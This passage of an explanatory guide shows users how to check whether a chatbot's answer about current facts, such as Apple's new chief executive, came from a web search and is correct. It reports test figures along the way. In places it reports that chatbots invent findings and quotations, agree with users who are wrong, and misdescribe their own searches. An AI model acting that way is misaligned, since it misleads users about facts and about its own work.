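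If the model didn't search, the answer about Apple is only as current as the model's training data, or as any older text in the conversation. If it did search, the answer is more likely to be right, but between a fifth and a third of the answers given after a search in Kale's test were wrong.

A longer list of searches doesn't mean the answer is more likely to be right. GPT-5-mini was right 84% of the time after one search and 68% after two, probably because it searched again when the first results were poor.

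### Open the link and find the claim

The next check is to open the linked page and look for the exact claim, using the browser's find function to search for a name or number. Illingworth (2026), in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, estimates that checking a figure this way takes about two minutes. When Illingworth asked Claude to summarize a paper Illingworth had co-written about poetry workshops and environmental change, Claude claimed the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%, but the study had not examined memory.

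Asking the chatbot to quote the sentence that supports its claim can save time. But the model can invent the quotation too, as Illingworth warns, so the user should search the page for the quoted words.

A citation supports the answer if the cited page contains the claim. If the claim is missing, the citation is bad, but the answer could still be true. The problem Illingworth now usually finds is that the chatbot cites a real source but overstates its findings, for example by presenting a correlation as a cause.

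Suppose the answer about Apple links to a news article that refers to "Apple CEO Tim Cook". The article supports the answer, but a user who checked only the article would accept a false claim.

### Check the page's date and origin

A user could spot the problem by checking the article's date. Apple (2026) announced in April that Ternus would become chief executive on September 1 and that Cook would continue in the role through the summer. An article from May that called Cook the chief executive was correct when published, but it can't show who runs Apple in December.

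A page dated after the most recent change is better evidence, though the date of its last update can mislead. After a company changes chief executives, an editor may add a paragraph to its old profile without correcting the name. A news report about the handover is more reliable because its writer had to consider who held the post. An undated page shouldn't settle a question about the present.

The publisher also matters. Apple's own leadership page is a more direct source than a profile on an investment blog, which may have copied the name from another site.

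Kale analyzed a sample of the wrong answers GPT-5-mini gave to the recent questions after searching. The search query was at fault in 45%, the sources were outdated, poor or insufficient in another 45%, and the model failed to use good evidence correctly in only 11%. For Haiku, the figures were 39%, 48% and 13%. Checking only that a page contains the claim would probably miss many of these errors, because a wrong answer can match an outdated page.

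### Find a source outside the conversation

The most useful check of the answer itself is to consult a source that the chatbot did not choose. In the Apple example, the user could open the company's leadership page. *Apple leadership page updated as John Ternus becomes the new CEO* (Mayo, 2026) reported on September 1 that Apple had changed the page. *Apple's new CEO, John Ternus, takes over from Tim Cook* (ABC News, 2026) confirmed the handover the same day.

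Pages that all repeat the same announcement don't count as independent sources. The reports from September confirm that Ternus took over as Apple's CEO, while ten articles based on the company's April press release would show only that it planned the change.

An organization's own website is usually the best source for who holds a post, though it may be slow to update and is less reliable if the leadership is disputed. A user who only wants to know who runs Apple could check Apple's website and skip every other check.

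An ordinary web search is also a good option if the user doesn't know where to look. Kale ran the 288 recent questions through Google and gave the models a summary of the top two results. The four models then got 85% to 91% right, compared with 61% to 71% when they used their own search tools. The two setups differed in several ways, so this doesn't show that Google has a better search engine, but it does suggest that the right answer was usually near the top of the results. The user should read the results rather than rely on an AI summary above them, which could make the same mistake as the chatbot.

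If the independent source agrees with the answer, the answer is probably right, although the user still won't know where the model got it. If they disagree, the user should compare the dates before deciding which to believe.

### Ask again with search off, then on

To find out where an answer came from, a user can ask the same question with and without search. Each attempt needs a new chat, because pages from an earlier search would otherwise stay in the context. It is also best to turn off saved memories, which could carry the old answer into the new chat.

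In Claude, the user can switch search off from the menu or tell the model not to search. If an app has no such switch, the prompt is the only option, and the user should check afterwards that no search took place. For the second attempt, the user can select Search in ChatGPT or write "Search the web" in the prompt to Claude. These are the main possible results for the question about Apple:

| Search off | Search on | Likely explanation |
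|---|---|---|
| Cook | Ternus | The search supplied the new name |
| Cook | Cook | The second search failed or found old pages, or the model relied on its memory |
| Ternus | Ternus | The model already knew about the change, so either source could have produced the second answer |
| Ternus | Cook | An old page misled the model |
| No answer | Ternus | The search supplied the name |

If the model answers differently with search on than with search off, that is good evidence that the search affected the answer, especially if the difference recurs when the user repeats both attempts. If the two answers match, the user can't tell whether the model needed the search.

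A model's training data may also include news of an upcoming change. A model trained on text from May 2026 could have learned that Ternus would take over in September. With search off, it would need today's date to give the right name.

The comparison is less useful for deciding which answer is right. In Kale's test on older facts, GPT-5-mini chose to search on 607 questions. The table compares its answers to them with search off and on:

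| GPT-5-mini's answers | Questions |
|---|---|
| Right both times | 218 |
| Wrong without search, right with it | 246 |
| Right without search, wrong with it | 26 |
| Wrong both times | 117 |

When only one of the two answers was right, it was the one with search in 246 of 272 cases (90%). But a user can see only whether the answers differ, and two wrong answers can also differ. Kale does not report how often they did. If they always differed, the answer with search was right in 246 of 389 disagreements (63%). The answer with search was therefore right in between 63% and 90% of disagreements, so it is the better choice when the two differ, but it still needs checking.

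Two matching answers can also both be wrong. If the two answers had matched every time both were wrong, only 218 of the 335 matching pairs (65%) would have been right. The real share was probably higher, but the data can't show by how much.

### Repeat the question

The user can also ask the same question several times in fresh chats, with the same search setting. If the chatbot names Cook in three replies and Ternus in two, at least some of the replies are wrong and the user should look the answer up. If it names Cook every time, the answer may still be wrong.

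Suppose, with an invented figure, that each reply has a 30% chance of being wrong. If the errors were independent, the chance that all five replies were wrong would be

$$0.3^5 \approx 0.002$$

or about 1 in 400. Repeated replies are not independent, though. They come from the same weights and often from the same web pages. If the model learned Cook's name from thousands of old articles, it could give the same wrong answer all five times, and the chance of five wrong replies could be close to the original 30%.

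Repeating a question works better when errors vary by chance, and it helped one of the research agents described earlier. It takes far more time than opening a link and is most useful for calculations and other questions with no single page to consult.

When a user compares replies, the links are a less reliable guide than the answers. Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT citations change when hidden search pipelines switch* describes a test by Chris Green, who ran 1,000 prompts up to ten times each and recorded 9,946 completed searches. ChatGPT gets its results from several search systems that users can't see, one of which was the main source in 88.1% of cases. Its citations changed when it switched between systems, so different links in a second reply may mean only that the app used a different one.

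### Why "Are you sure?" is weak evidence

Asking "Are you sure?" takes less effort than any of these checks, but it usually gives the model no new information about Apple. The model answers from the same weights and the same conversation, which now includes its own statement that Cook is the chief executive. As earlier sections described, models tend to rate an answer more highly when it is their own, and they often can't tell a right answer from a plausible wrong one.

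A change of answer isn't reliable evidence either. A model may give up a correct answer because the question implies that it may be wrong. Illingworth notes that chatbots will agree with users who are wrong.

Asking "Did you look that up?" has a similar weakness, because the model can give a false account of its own search. Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* warns that Gemini can misrepresent how it works, including when users ask how it cites sources or provides fresh information. If the chatbot says it checked Apple's website, the user should look for that page in the search record.

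Either question may lead the model to run a new search, whose results are real evidence. Asking for a search directly is simpler, for example with "Search Apple's website for its current chief executive and give the date of the page". OpenAI likewise suggests asking ChatGPT to search again with a specific source, date or location when a result looks wrong.

The table lists the checks roughly in order of effort, with the two follow-up questions at the end:

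| Check | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Look for a search record | That a search ran | Whether the answer depended on the results; a missing link doesn't rule out a search |
| Open the link and find the claim | Whether the page supports the answer | Whether the page is right, and whether the model used it |
| Check the page's date and origin | Whether the page could reflect the latest change | Whether its information is accurate |
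| Find an independent source | Whether the answer is probably right | Where the model got it |
| Ask with search off, then on | Whether search changed the answer | Which source produced the answer when both replies match |
| Repeat the question | Whether the answer is stable | Whether the model makes the same mistake every time |
| Ask "Are you sure?" or "Did you look that up?" | Very little, unless the model runs a new search | Whether the answer is right, and where it came from |
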